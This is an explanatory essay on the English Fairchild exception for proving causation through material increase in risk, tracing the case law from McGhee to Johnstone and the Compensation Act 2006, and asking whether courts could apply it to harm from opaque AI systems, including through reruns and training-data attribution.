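# The Fairchild exception on material contribution to risk as a model for AI causation

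## What problem of proof did McGhee and Fairchild solve?

The Fairchild exception is a rule of English tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Ordinarily a claimant must prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. Under the exception, when nobody can show scientifically whose carelessness caused the injury, the claimant need only prove that the defendant's carelessness materially (more than trivially) increased the risk of it. The rule is named after a 2002 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, about workers with an asbestos cancer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on English law and new technology, suggested that courts might reason similarly about harm from opaque AI systems, whose outputs are hard to explain.

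Suppose a man works ten years for one employer and ten for another, and both negligently expose him to the same amount of asbestos dust. Decades later he develops mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that almost always comes from asbestos. If the dust from one job or the other triggered the disease, each employer's dust has a 50% chance of being the cause. A civil claimant must show a probability above 50%, so the man loses against both employers, even though everyone in court agrees that one of them gave him the disease. With three employers responsible for equal exposure, the chance for each drops to 33%.

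### The ordinary rule

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused damage that the law compensates. In the asbestos cases, the difficulty lies entirely in proving causation. Lord Phillips restated the ordinary rule in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a later mesothelioma case in the UK Supreme Court in which he reviewed the whole line of decisions. Under this rule, known as the but-for test, the claimant must prove that he would not have suffered the damage but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. He must prove this on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that the causal link is more likely than not.

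The standard is all or nothing. Lord Phillips's example was Hotson, a 1987 case about a boy of 13 who injured his hip falling out of a tree. The hospital negligently took five days to diagnose the injury, and he was left with a permanent disability. According to the medical evidence, there was a 75% likelihood that the fall alone had already made the disability inevitable. The trial judge treated the boy as having lost a 25% chance of recovery, but the House of Lords held that he had failed to prove causation because, on the balance of probabilities, the delay had made no difference.

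Lord Phillips acknowledged that a court applying this standard will sometimes get the facts wrong. Some defendants pay for damage they did not cause, and others escape liability for damage they did cause. Critics of the Fairchild exception complain of the first kind of error, which this standard also produces.

### Contributing to the harm and contributing to the risk

English law already had one way around the but-for test before the asbestos litigation. In Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), a foundry worker contracted pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, after years of inhaling silica dust. Some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, for which the employer was not at fault, and the rest came from swing grinders, where the employer had breached a statutory duty. The worker could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. But the disease gets worse as dust accumulates,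 so the grinder dust had certainly done some of the damage, and the House of Lords held the employer liable because its breach had materially contributed to the disease.

Lawyers call this material contribution to damage. The claimant still has to prove that the breach played a real part in making him ill, but not that the part was decisive. Material contribution to risk requires much less. The claimant has to prove only that the breach made the illness more likely, even though it may have played no part in causing it.

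The second idea entered the law in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords. Mr McGhee normally emptied pipe kilns at a brickworks. In March 1967 his employers sent him to the brick kilns, where the work was much hotter and dustier. They provided no washing facilities, so he cycled home caked in sweat and brick dust, and within days he had dermatitis. The employers breached their duty only by failing to provide showers, not by having him work in the dust. According to the case summary on swarb.co.uk, his own expert could say only that the lack of washing had increased the risk.

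The difficulty here was different from the one in Bonnington. The dermatitis might already have started when Mr McGhee got on his bicycle, in which case a shower would not have helped, or the extra half-hour or so of dust might have made the difference. Nobody understood the mechanism well enough to say which. Lord Reid nevertheless accepted evidence that the ride home "added materially to the risk that this disease might develop", and Mr McGhee won.

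Lord Salmon used figures to argue that the ordinary test was inadequate. In his first example, 52% of the men in some process would contract dermatitis even with showers, and 90% without them. He said the employer would not be liable, because a man would more likely than not have fallen ill anyway. But if the first figure were 48%, he said, the employer would be liable even if the missing showers raised the risk only to 60%. Lord Salmon thought such results made no sense. In 2011 Lord Phillips agreed that they were capricious but saw nothing in them contrary to the common law, since the balance of probabilities can by its nature produce capricious results. The arithmetic in the second example is also doubtful. Among 100 men without showers, 60 fall ill, and 48 of them would have done so anyway. Only 12 of the 60, or 20%, owe their illness to the missing showers, so a court that counted this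 way would not hold that employer liable either.

Lord Phillips could not find reasoning common to all five judges in McGhee. Lawyers now generally accept the reading that most of the judges treated contributing to the risk of dermatitis as equal to contributing to the dermatitis itself.

### The retreat in Wilsher

If that equation held everywhere, it would transform medical negligence, where very often the most anyone can prove is that a careless doctor made a bad outcome more likely. The House of Lords prevented this in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). Martin Wilsher was born nearly three months early, weighing 1,200 grams. Hospital staff put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, and two doctors failed to notice the mistake on the X-ray. The catheter's sensor therefore gave false readings of his blood oxygen, and he argued that this led staff to give him too much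 oxygen until the next morning. He later developed retrolental fibroplasia, an incurable condition of the retina that blinded him in one eye and badly damaged the sight of the other.

Too much oxygen can cause the condition, but premature babies who have received no extra oxygen also develop it. Doctors had linked it with four other conditions, all of which Martin had. The experts disagreed sharply, and the hospital's experts denied that the oxygen level had been high enough, for long enough, to play any part.

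The trial judge relied on McGhee to put the burden on the hospital to disprove causation, and awarded £116,199.14. A majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the award but read McGhee differently. Lord Justice Mustill reasoned that if a person breaches a duty not to create or increase a risk, and injury of that kind follows, the court treats the breach as having caused the injury. Lord Phillips later called this principled and coherent, but said it "fundamentally rewrote the law of causation".

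Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson dissented, and the House of Lords adopted his dissent. He pointed out that brick dust was the only possible cause in McGhee. Everyone knew that dust had caused the dermatitis, and the dispute was about which dust. Wilsher had five possible causes, and a failure to guard against one was no evidence that it, rather than one of the other four, had done the harm. Lord Bridge went further and said that McGhee "laid down no new principle of law whatever". In his view, the judges there had simply drawn a robust inference from the facts. The House held that the claim was not made out, but instead of dismissing it, sent the question of causation back for a retrial, by which time Martin was nearly ten.

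### Fairchild

That left workers with mesothelioma in a poor position. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002), the House of Lords heard three of their cases together. Arthur Fairchild had cut asbestos sheeting for a builder, partly while renovating a factory whose occupier admitted a breach of duty, and may earlier have built packing cases for asbestos-lined ovens. He died at 60. Mr Fox had spent under two years in the 1950s as a lagger, fitting and stripping pipe insulation, and a witness described him as covered in dust from head to foot. He then worked for some 34 years in the Liverpool docks, where he regularly moved asbestos cargo for employers whom nobody could now identify. Mr Matthews, who was still alive, had spent five or six weeks in a very dusty pipe factory and later four years at a cement company, where he was near asbestos lagging every working day.

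In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2001), the Court of Appeal had rejected all three claims on the orthodox ground that no claimant could show that any particular defendant had probably caused the disease. It would not apply *McGhee*, partly because of what Lord Bridge had said about that case in *Wilsher*, and partly because the Coal Board's dust had undoubtedly caused Mr McGhee's dermatitis, while an asbestos defendant might have had nothing to do with the cancer.

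Lord Bingham's account of the science explains why the claimants could not prove causation. The more asbestos dust a person inhales, the greater the risk of mesothelioma. But it may take one fibre, a few or many to cause the disease, and medical opinion held none of these possibilities more probable than the others. Further exposure does not make the disease worse once it has begun, so the claimants could not rely on Bonnington. In a disease that gets worse with each dose, every careless employer has done some of the damage, but mesothelioma is an indivisible injury, so an employer's dust may have caused all of it or none.

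All five judges allowed the appeals, each giving a separate judgment. Four of them rejected Lord Bridge's reading of McGhee, and only Lord Hutton accepted it. Lord Nicholls explained that the medical evidence in McGhee could not support even a robust inference that the missing showers had caused the dermatitis. The judges in McGhee had accepted a weaker causal link, and the judges in Fairchild did the same. They still thought that the result in Wilsher was right. Lord Bingham, Lord Hutton and Lord Rodger thought so because Wilsher involved five different possible causes, but Lord Hoffmann did not accept that explanation.

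### The conditions

None of the judges wanted the exception to swallow the rule, but they drew its edges in different places. Lord Bingham was the strictest. He answered yes to a question with six parts:

1. The worker was in the employment of both A and B, at different times and for differing periods.
2. Both had a duty to take reasonable care, or all practicable measures, to stop him inhaling asbestos dust, because of the known risk of mesothelioma.
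3. Both broke that duty, so that he inhaled too much dust in each job.
4. He has mesothelioma.
5. The court can effectively rule out any cause other than asbestos dust at work.
6. Because of the current limits of human science, he cannot prove on the balance of probabilities that the disease came from the dust at A, or at B, or at both taken together.

Lord Bingham confined his decision to claims that meet all six conditions "and to no other case", although he expected later courts to develop the principle by analogy.

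Lord Hoffmann gave five features that together justified the exception, and he repeated them in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), where the House of Lords went on to decide how much each employer must pay. First, the employer's duty was specifically meant to protect employees from unnecessary exposure to the risk of this disease. Second, the duty was meant to give them a right to compensation if a breach injured them. Third, greater exposure to asbestos meant a greater risk of the disease. Fourth, medical science could not show whose asbestos had probably caused the fatal change in a cell, except where there had been only one significant exposure. Fifth, the employee had contracted the disease from which the duty should have protected him.

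Two of these features concern the purpose of the duty, which Lord Bingham's list treats more concretely. Lord Hoffmann's list does not require the possible causes to be of the same kind, and the judges openly disagreed on this point. Lord Bingham accepted equating risk with contribution where "a single noxious agent" was involved, but thought it quite another matter where several different agents might equally have done the damage. Lord Hutton also spoke of one causative agent. Lord Rodger required the injury to come from the same agency as the defendant's wrongdoing, or from one that worked in substantially the same way, such as a different dust that could cause the same injury by the same route. Lord Hoffmann would have dropped the requirement. He could not see why the difference between two dusts should defeat the claim of a worker who had breathed asbestos and some other dust, if both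 could cause the same cancer.

Four years later, in Barker, Lord Hoffmann said of his earlier view, "I think it was wrong". He now held that the competing cause must have worked by the same mechanism, so the exception does not cover a lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking. This requirement has been part of the law ever since. The Court of Appeal's conditions in Hull v Sanderson, as summarised in the New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008), closely follow Lord Rodger's and include the requirement that the causes involve the same agency.

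The reason for the single-agent requirement is less settled than the requirement itself. In *Fairchild II*, Robert Stevens (2006), an Oxford academic and barrister, welcomed Barker on the day it came out but added that he still could not understand why a single agent made a difference. Lord Phillips likewise observed that neither Lord Bingham nor Lord Rodger had explained the principle behind it. Browne-Wilkinson's dissent probably contains the best defence. If there is only one agent, the claimant has at least proved that the defendant created the kind of danger that hurt him, which he has not proved if there are five.

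Lord Phillips also questioned the condition that proof be impossible. If risk rises in proportion to the dust inhaled, a court could compare the exposures and estimate the probability that each employer was responsible. An employer with 70% of the exposure would be liable under the ordinary test, and one with 5% would not. Nobody in Fairchild had tried to prove the case this way. The judges seem to have assumed that causation could not be proved unless medical science could settle it with certainty, but civil courts routinely work with probabilities. This serious criticism suggests that the exception is broader than the problem of proof required. The problem remains, however, when no employer accounts for more than half the exposure, as with two equal exposures or many small ones.

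### Is it fair to the employer?

One of Lord Bingham's two reasons for relaxing the test concerned the duty itself. If a worker with two careless employers could never prove his case, an employer could gain complete immunity from mesothelioma claims by hiring only people who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere. The duty to protect them from the disease would still exist, but nobody could enforce it. This fits with Lord Hoffmann's first two features, since a right to compensation that fails whenever a second employer was also careless is of little use to people who change jobs.

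The other reason is fairness to the victim. Lord Bingham accepted that it can be called unjust to make a defendant pay when nobody has shown, even on the balance of probabilities, that it caused the damage. But he thought this was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim" when the employers had a duty to protect the worker from that very harm and failed to do so.

The objection is that some employers will pay for a cancer they did not cause, and the judges did not deny it. Lord Rodger called the result "rough justice" and said that the court must face this squarely. He answered that if science could one day show who caused the disease, some employers made to pay might turn out not to have caused it, but under the opposite rule some employers who escaped liability might turn out to have caused it.

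This answer seems convincing in the example of the two equal employers. Denying the claim certainly wrongs the claimant, because one of the two made him ill, while holding both liable overcharges at most one employer, who was also careless. Courts already accept nearly as high a risk of error under the ordinary standard of proof, since a defendant who is 51% likely to have caused the harm pays in full.

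The argument for the exception is less convincing when some of the risk was nobody's fault. In Fairchild, Lord Bingham relied on the fact that only a breach of duty could have caused the disease. But in McGhee, the man might have developed dermatitis from the dust of ordinary work even if his employers had provided showers. Lord Rodger reserved his opinion on whether the exception could apply where the other source of risk was a natural event or somebody else's lawful act.

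The answer also weakens as the defendant's share of the risk shrinks. Within a week of the judgment, Stevens described on an academic mailing list a man exposed to asbestos for six years by one employer and for a single day by another. Stevens thought that, on the majority's reasoning, the man could recover his full loss from the employer of one day. Watthey (2002) took up the case on the same list in *Fairchild Again*. The judges in Fairchild did not have to decide whether such an employer should pay only for its share, because none of the defendants had argued the point.

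## How far does the exception reach, and who pays?

Four years after *Fairchild*, in *Barker v Corus* (2006), defendants argued that an employer liable under the exception should pay only a share of the damages, equal to its share of the risk. The House of Lords agreed by four votes to one. It also extended the exception to workers who had breathed some of their asbestos through their own fault or nobody's.

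Mr Barker died of mesothelioma in 1996. He had worked with asbestos for six weeks in 1958 for a company that later became insolvent, for about six months in 1962 for a company that later became Corus, and on at least three occasions between 1968 and 1975 as a self-employed plasterer. Both employers had been negligent, and the parties agreed that Mr Barker had failed to take reasonable care of himself as a plasterer. The trial judge ordered Corus to pay for the whole disease, less 20% for Mr Barker's carelessness. Corus could recover nothing from the insolvent company, which had no identifiable insurer.

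### Innocent exposure and the victim's own

Corus argued that the exception could not apply if Mr Barker might have caused his own disease. Lord Hoffmann answered with an example. If employers first had a duty to take precautions against asbestos in 1962, a man who worked for the same employer from 1955 to 1980 could sue under McGhee, even though the innocent exposure before 1962 might have caused his cancer. If the employer had sold the business in 1962, one company would be responsible for the innocent years and another for the negligent ones. Lord Hoffmann thought it would do the law little credit if the man's claim depended on whether the buyer had bought the business or the shares in the company. He concluded that once the law allows a claim despite some innocent exposure, it does not matter whether that exposure came from another employer, from nature or from the victim himself.

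Lord Rodger had left open in Fairchild whether another employer's innocent exposure should defeat a claim. He now accepted that it should not, but he was more hesitant about exposure for which the victim alone was responsible. He agreed to apply the exception to Mr Barker only because the majority had limited Corus's liability to a share of the damages. Lady Hale and Lord Walker also thought that limiting the damages made a wide exception easier to justify.

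### Paying for a risk

Ordinarily, anyone who causes an indivisible injury is jointly and severally liable, which means they owe the claimant the whole sum and may then recover shares from others who caused it. Lord Hoffmann accepted that this rule would apply if the judges in Fairchild had treated each employer as having caused the cancer. But he read most of them as refusing to adopt that fiction and openly accepting the creation of a risk as sufficient for liability. He reasoned that if an employer is liable for creating a risk, then the risk is the damage it has done. Unlike the cancer, a risk can be divided between employers, just as a person who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than a person who buys one.

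A claimant cannot sue for the risk alone, because the exception applies only once they have the disease. The court then works out the full damages and divides them according to each defendant's contribution to the risk. Lord Hoffmann expected the length of exposure to be the most practical measure of that contribution, with allowance for the intensity of exposure and the type of asbestos.

He also thought this was fairer. Someone who has caused an injury should not pay less just because somebody else caused it too, but that argument does not apply to an employer who may not have caused it. He pointed to American litigation over DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that injured their daughters years later. About 300 manufacturers had sold it over 24 years, so most daughters could not identify the one whose drug had injured them. Courts in California and New York made each manufacturer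 pay according to its share of the market.

The arithmetic supports him. If an employer was responsible for 45% of the exposure in each of 100 similar cases, it probably caused about 45 of the cancers. Paying 45% of the damages in all 100 cases would cost it about as much as paying full damages in those 45. The calculation assumes that risk rises in proportion to exposure. Lord Phillips later doubted this in Sienkiewicz, because the timing of exposure may matter as well as the amount.

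Lord Rodger dissented. He thought the majority were rewriting McGhee and Fairchild, since the claimants in those cases had sued for a disease or a death, not for a risk. Even Corus's barrister had disclaimed the idea that the risk was the damage. He also objected that the majority were creating an "enclave" with rules that the courts had rejected elsewhere. A year earlier, in Gregg v Scott, the House of Lords had refused damages to a patient whose doctor's negligent delay had reduced his chance of surviving cancer.

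His most practical objection was about insolvency. In ordinary cases, a defendant who contributed 5% to an indivisible injury pays for all of it if nobody else can. The majority were now making the victim, rather than the other wrongdoers, bear the loss when one wrongdoer has no money. In Mr Patterson's case, which the House heard with Barker, two companies accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure, and both they and their insurers were insolvent, so his family could recover less than 17% of the damages.

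Lady Hale agreed with Lord Rodger that the damage was the disease, but she still voted to limit each defendant's liability to a share. She thought it fair that defendants who may have done no harm should pay only in proportion to the risk they created. This seems a better justification than Lord Hoffmann's, because it reaches the same result without redefining the damage as the risk of cancer.

### Parliament's answer

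The UK Parliament reversed Barker for mesothelioma victims within three months. The House of Lords gave judgment on 3 May 2006, and the Compensation Act received Royal Assent on 25 July, according to the Department for Constitutional Affairs' explanatory notes. Under section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, anyone liable for negligently exposing a mesothelioma victim to asbestos is liable for the whole of the damage, jointly and severally with anyone else responsible. This applies even if the victim also breathed asbestos elsewhere, whether or not anyone was at fault for it. The person who pays can claim contributions from the others, and the court normally considers how long each of them exposed the victim. The court can still reduce the damages if the victim was careless.

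Suppose a man's damages are £200,000, and employers A, B and C were responsible for 45%, 35% and 20% of his exposure. C is insolvent and has no insurer.

| Rule | A finally pays | B finally pays | Claimant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Barker | £90,000 | £70,000 | £160,000 |
| Compensation Act, section 3 | £112,500 | £87,500 | £200,000 |

Under the but-for test the man gets nothing, because no employer is more likely than not to have caused the disease. Under Barker, A and B pay their own shares and he loses the £40,000 that C should have paid. Under the Act he can collect the whole £200,000 from either A or B, so they cover C's £40,000 between them. If A pays him, it can recover £87,500 from B, since their periods of exposure are in the ratio 45 to 35.

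Parliament changed the damages without narrowing the exception. An employer can now owe the full sum, less a reduction for the victim's own carelessness, even when the victim was responsible for some of the exposure. Lord Rodger had thought that result too unjust to accept.

### A single negligent employer

The UK Supreme Court decided a more extreme case, Sienkiewicz, in 2011. Enid Costello worked at a factory in Ellesmere Port from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma at 74. Her employer, Greif, had negligently let asbestos dust spread from the factory floor to the areas where she worked. The factory was her only known source of asbestos at work, but everybody breathes some asbestos in ordinary air. The trial judge found that her work had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, an increase of 18%. He dismissed the claim because Greif had not at least doubled her risk.

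The Supreme Court decided that the exception applied even when one negligent employer was the only wrongdoer. On the judge's figures, Greif was responsible for 4.39 of the 28.39 cases per million, or about 15% of the total risk. If the damages were £200,000, Greif would owe about £31,000 under Barker but the full amount under the Act. Lord Phillips called the consequences for minor contributors "draconian" but said that Parliament had willed them.

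He also corrected the Court of Appeal's misreading of the Act. Section 3 fixes the damages once the common law has made somebody liable for increasing a risk, but it does not create that liability. The judges could therefore still go back to the ordinary test if science came to explain how the disease starts.

This result is much harder to defend than Fairchild. If the judge's estimate was right, there was roughly an 85% chance that Greif's negligence had nothing to do with Mrs Costello's death, and no other wrongdoer was involved. Lord Phillips doubted that the estimate was that precise. He thought early and late exposures might work together to cause the disease, in which case Greif's share of the dust would understate its part in the disease.

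The Supreme Court of Canada chose a narrower rule in *Clements v Clements* (2012). Mr Clements was driving an overloaded motorcycle too fast, with his wife behind him, when a nail fell out of the rear tyre. He lost control, and she suffered a severe brain injury. The trial judge found that she could not prove scientifically that a lower speed and a lighter load would have prevented the crash, but allowed her to rely on material contribution to risk. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial under the but-for test. In Canada, a claimant can rely on material contribution to risk only if she would not have been injured without the negligence of two or more wrongdoers taken together, and she cannot prove which of them caused the injury because each can blame the others.

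A claim against two negligent employers who together caused all of a man's exposure would meet this requirement. The claim against Greif would not, because Greif was the only wrongdoer. Mr Barker's widow would have had to prove that the two employers, rather than her husband's own plastering work, had probably caused his cancer. The Canadian rule therefore keeps the strongest argument for the exception, that somebody at fault certainly or probably did the harm, and rejects the English extensions that this argument does not support.

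### How small an increase counts?

English law requires only a more than trivial increase in risk. In Sienkiewicz, Lord Phillips rejected the argument that the defendant must have doubled the background exposure, and doubted that anyone could ever define the threshold in numbers. He noted that in a 2007 case the employer's barrister had conceded that a week's exposure was enough. Lord Brown exaggerated when he called mesothelioma claims a "lost cause" for defendants. According to Clyde & Co's *What is a material increase in risk?* (2025), defendants have since defeated a number of these claims, many because the exposure was low.

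One of those defendants won in the Court of Appeal in *Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited* (2025). Elaine Johnstone worked for about seven and a half years in a garage office, across a yard from a workshop where a mechanic used compressed air to blow asbestos dust out of brakes and clutches. She died of mesothelioma in 2019. The garage admitted that the practice was unsafe but denied that it had materially increased her risk of the disease.

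Her husband's lawyers compared the amount of asbestos she was exposed to at the garage with the amount from the general environment. The trial judge had put her exposure at the garage at between 0.001 and 0.002 fibre-years (fibres per millilitre of air, multiplied by years of exposure), and her lifetime exposure from the general environment at 0.046. On this method, the garage had added between 2% and 4.3% to her environmental exposure.

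The garage's lawyers compared risks instead, which let them account for the type of asbestos. The brakes and clutches contained chrysotile, the least dangerous of the three main commercial types. An expert used a statistical model published in 2000 to estimate that her exposure at the garage would cause 0.022 deaths per 100,000 people. He put the background risk at 50 per 100,000, so the increase was 0.044%. For the same exposure, the results of the two methods differed by a factor of about 100.

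The judge preferred the second method and found an increase of 0.1% or less. The husband's lawyers accepted that this was not material if the calculation was right, but they had good reason to question it. The model came from studies of people with heavy exposure, and the expert had applied it to doses 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The husband's statistician said that with such a method "you probably could get pretty much any answer you wanted". The garage's expert had also conceded at trial that the background risk might be as low as 10 per 100,000, which the judge overlooked.

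The Court of Appeal agreed that he had overlooked it, but the lower figure still gave an increase of only 0.22%. The husband's lawyers could reach 2.2% by combining the highest estimate of the risk from the garage with the lowest estimate of the background risk, but they had raised this too late. The court dismissed the appeal because the judge was entitled to accept the evidence he did, and declined to say whether his method was right in general. It also did not decide whether 2% would be enough, because the garage had not argued that it was too low.

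The court did settle two points of principle. First, the exception relieves a claimant from proving that the breach caused the disease, but not from proving that it materially increased the risk. The court therefore rejected the argument by the husband's lawyers that whoever creates a risk must bear the consequences of every uncertainty in the evidence. Second, a risk can be material even if a doctor would call it medically insignificant, contrary to the garage's alternative argument. For example, a risk of 0.9 in 100,000 sounds negligible, but an employer who created it against a background risk of 0.1 in 100,000 would be responsible for nine-tenths of the total.

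The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal on 15 October 2025, according to *Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal in key mesothelioma case* (2025) by Weightmans, the garage's solicitors. An 18% increase in risk is therefore enough and 0.1% is too little. No appeal court has set a threshold between them, and the choice of method can decide the case.

### Outside mesothelioma

Section 3 covers only mesothelioma, so outside it the courts have had to decide what remains of *Barker*. In *Durham v BAI* (2012), insurers relied on Lord Hoffmann's reasoning to argue that their policies, which covered employers' liability for disease, did not cover an employer liable only for creating a risk. Most of the Supreme Court judges disagreed, with Lord Phillips dissenting. The majority treated the employer as liable for the mesothelioma itself, on the basis of a weaker causal link than usual. This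 was close to what Lord Rodger and Lady Hale had said in *Barker*.

The UK Supreme Court kept proportionate shares even after the theory behind them had been rejected. *International Energy Group v Zurich* (2015) came from Guernsey, where the Compensation Act did not apply. One employer had exposed a man to asbestos for 27 years, and Zurich had insured it for six of them. The court held that Barker was still the common law wherever no statute had displaced it, so Zurich had to cover only its share of the compensation, about 22%.

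In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied the same rule to lung cancer. Mr Heneghan had smoked, which would have ruled out the exception if it had been unclear whether asbestos or smoking caused the cancer. But statistical evidence showed that asbestos had probably contributed, so the only open question was whose asbestos it was. The six employers were responsible for about 35% of his exposure. His family argued that each had materially contributed to the cancer itself, which would have entitled them to full damages. The court rejected this argument because the family could not prove that any one employer's dust had contributed, and it applied the Fairchild exception with Barker shares instead.

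Those six employers would together owe about £70,000 of £200,000 in damages. If Mr Heneghan had died of mesothelioma, his family could have collected the full £200,000 from any one of them. In a House of Commons debate on 16 March 2026, an MP called this kind of difference an injustice and urged the government to review section 3 (Hansard, *Asbestos-related Lung Cancer*, 2026). Unless Parliament extends the section, a claimant who brings a harm other than mesothelioma within the exception can recover from each defendant only in proportion to the risk that defendant created, and loses the share of any defendant who is insolvent or cannot be found.

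## Does the exception fit harm from an opaque AI system?

The UKJT suggested only tentatively that Fairchild could be used for AI. It wrote in its final statement that if AI's "black box" nature makes it scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened, this "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way" (quoted by the barrister Mandagere, 2026, in *You could be liable for not using AI*). It did not recommend that a court should do so. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, said the team deliberately avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be, the Law Gazette reported in July 2026.

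The UKJT also played down the problem that the exception would solve. *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, noted that the UKJT's draft called AI's problems of proof "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. *FutureProof* (2026), by another law firm, Mills & Reeve, found the same view in the final statement. Lavy thought the gap in the law was more theoretical than real, and pointed to mesothelioma as a case where courts had found a solution. That comparison works only if AI claims are hard to prove for the same reason as asbestos claims. If they are hard to prove because records are missing or experts are expensive, Fairchild is the wrong precedent.

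Lawyers disagree about how much the UKJT meant. Mills & Reeve understood the UKJT to see no reason why Fairchild could not apply to AI. Whittaker, a member of the UKJT's expert group, listed the exception in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* among the mechanisms English law already has. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* is more cautious. It says the UKJT had in mind a "systematic impossibility of proving causation" and acknowledged that courts have not applied the approach outside personal injury, although some people argue that they should. That limit would exclude many AI claims, such as one by a business that lost money on an AI system's bad forecast. The UKJT's use of the word "might" supports the cautious reading. No court has settled the matter, and as far as the UKJT could tell in July 2026, English courts had not yet applied the law of negligence to an AI failure.

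The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, had described the difficulty a year earlier in *AI and the Law* (2025). If nobody knows how or why a system produced an output, a claimant may struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the way the defendant trained, developed or deployed the system. The claimant will probably need expensive experts, and developers may protect the relevant data as trade secrets. The Law Commission proposed no reforms.

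The UKJT wrote in its draft that it "remains to be seen" whether courts would treat causation differently for AI. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026) replied in February that this left injured people in a weak position, because any law firm taking on such a case would run a very large risk and claimants would find it difficult to get a lawyer. The UKJT expanded its discussion of causation in the final statement but still used the word "might", which a firm cannot rely on when deciding whether to take a case.

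### What exactly does nobody know?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for tumours on scans. The tool reports a patient's scan as clear, and she later dies of cancer. Her family may face three gaps in knowledge.

The family may be unable to show that the tool's answer made any difference, since the cancer may already have been untreatable at the time of the scan. English courts dealt with this kind of uncertainty in Hotson and Gregg v Scott, and the claimants lost. Fairchild would not help the family, because everyone in that case agreed that asbestos had caused the disease.

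A claimant may be unable to explain why an AI tool gave a wrong answer, which is what people usually mean by opacity. They can often still win, because a court can often apply the but-for test without understanding the mechanism. If a hospital was careless to rely on an untested tool that missed a tumour, the patient's family need only show that a radiologist working without the tool would probably have seen it. Lavy similarly argued that in most real examples the cause of the harm is somebody's decision to use AI, or not to use it.

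The Law Commission's example of a cleaning robot that injures an infant also illustrates this. Nobody can tell whether the robot mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess. Either way, the child would not have been hurt without the robot. The family might still lose, but only because the makers in the example had tested the robot rigorously and followed every standard, so perhaps nobody was careless.

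The gap that resembles the one in Fairchild is uncertainty about whose carelessness led to the output. The training data supplier, the model's developer and the hospital may all have been careless, and any of their mistakes could explain the missed tumour. The system's opacity stops the family from tracing the output back to one of them.

This gap does not always arise when several parties are careless. Suppose a supplier labels tumours as healthy tissue in the training data, which causes the tool to miss a patient's tumour, and a radiologist skips a check that would have caught it. The tumour would have been found if either the labels had been correct or the radiologist had done the check, so each mistake is a but-for cause. Under the ordinary rules, the supplier and the hospital are each liable for the whole loss, provided each owed the patient a duty of care. The Law Commission listed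 seven steps in building and running an AI system, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use, and mistakes at different steps will often combine in this way.

The Fairchild problem arises when one mistake or another caused the harm and nobody can show which. For example, two suppliers might each provide a batch of mislabelled scans, either of which could have trained the tool to miss this type of tumour. Even then, the patient may not need to choose between the suppliers. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain in *New tech old law part 2* that an NHS trust has a duty to its patients that it cannot pass on to others, so it would be liable for a defect in a tool it had bought and could then seek a contribution from the developer.

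### Running the system again

Nobody could test whether Mr Fairchild would have become ill without one employer's dust, but an expert can sometimes run a similar test on an AI system. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT expected experiments of this kind to fill some gaps in the evidence, including simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails (restrictions on what a system may output).

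The expert needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and settings, and the user's input. They then change one thing and run the system many times, because many systems choose their outputs partly at random. Suppose a chatbot gives a particular piece of dangerous advice in 30 of 1,000 runs without a safety filter, and in 3 of 1,000 with it. A developer who carelessly left out the filter is then responsible for 27 of every 30 such answers, or 90%. The claimant passes the but-for test even though nobody has explained how the model works.

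This is possible only if somebody has kept the model and the records. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to consider early how to preserve audit logs, metadata and testing documents. If a developer has deleted the old version, the claimant's problem is a lack of records, whereas Lord Bingham required the obstacle to come from the limits of human science. Mandagere's summary of the UKJT's statement mentions Fairchild only for scientific opacity. For missing records, it mentions a different principle, which favours the claimant when the defendant's breach caused the gap in the evidence.

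High costs and trade secrets are not limits of science either. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers gave the example of a fridge that catches fire after a software update. The owner has the fridge but no access to the software. Fairchild would be of little help because, under Johnstone, the owner would still have to prove a material increase in risk, which also requires evidence about the software.

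Mistakes in training data are harder to test, because training spreads the influence of the data through the whole model. Finding out what the model would have done with different data requires retraining it. Doing this for each training example is typically computationally infeasible, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), so researchers instead estimate how a small change in the weight given to one example would affect the output. These estimates are not yet reliable enough to decide a close case. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods gave inconsistent results when only the order of the training data changed.

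A claimant who suspects a particular batch of data has an easier task, since an expert can remove or correct the whole batch and retrain. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers put false facts into a language model's training data, such as by changing Italy to Canada. For each subject, they removed the ten examples that a tracing method ranked as most influential and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often, and the specialised tracing methods worked better than simpler ones.

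Even retraining gives only a probability. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the process starts from random values and takes the data in random batches. An expert would therefore have to retrain several times and report how often the harmful output disappeared. The result also depends on the comparison. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines an example's influence only relative to a specified change in the data and a specified way of retraining. In a negligence claim, the natural comparison is with what a careful supplier would have provided, which usually means correctly labelled scans rather than no scans.

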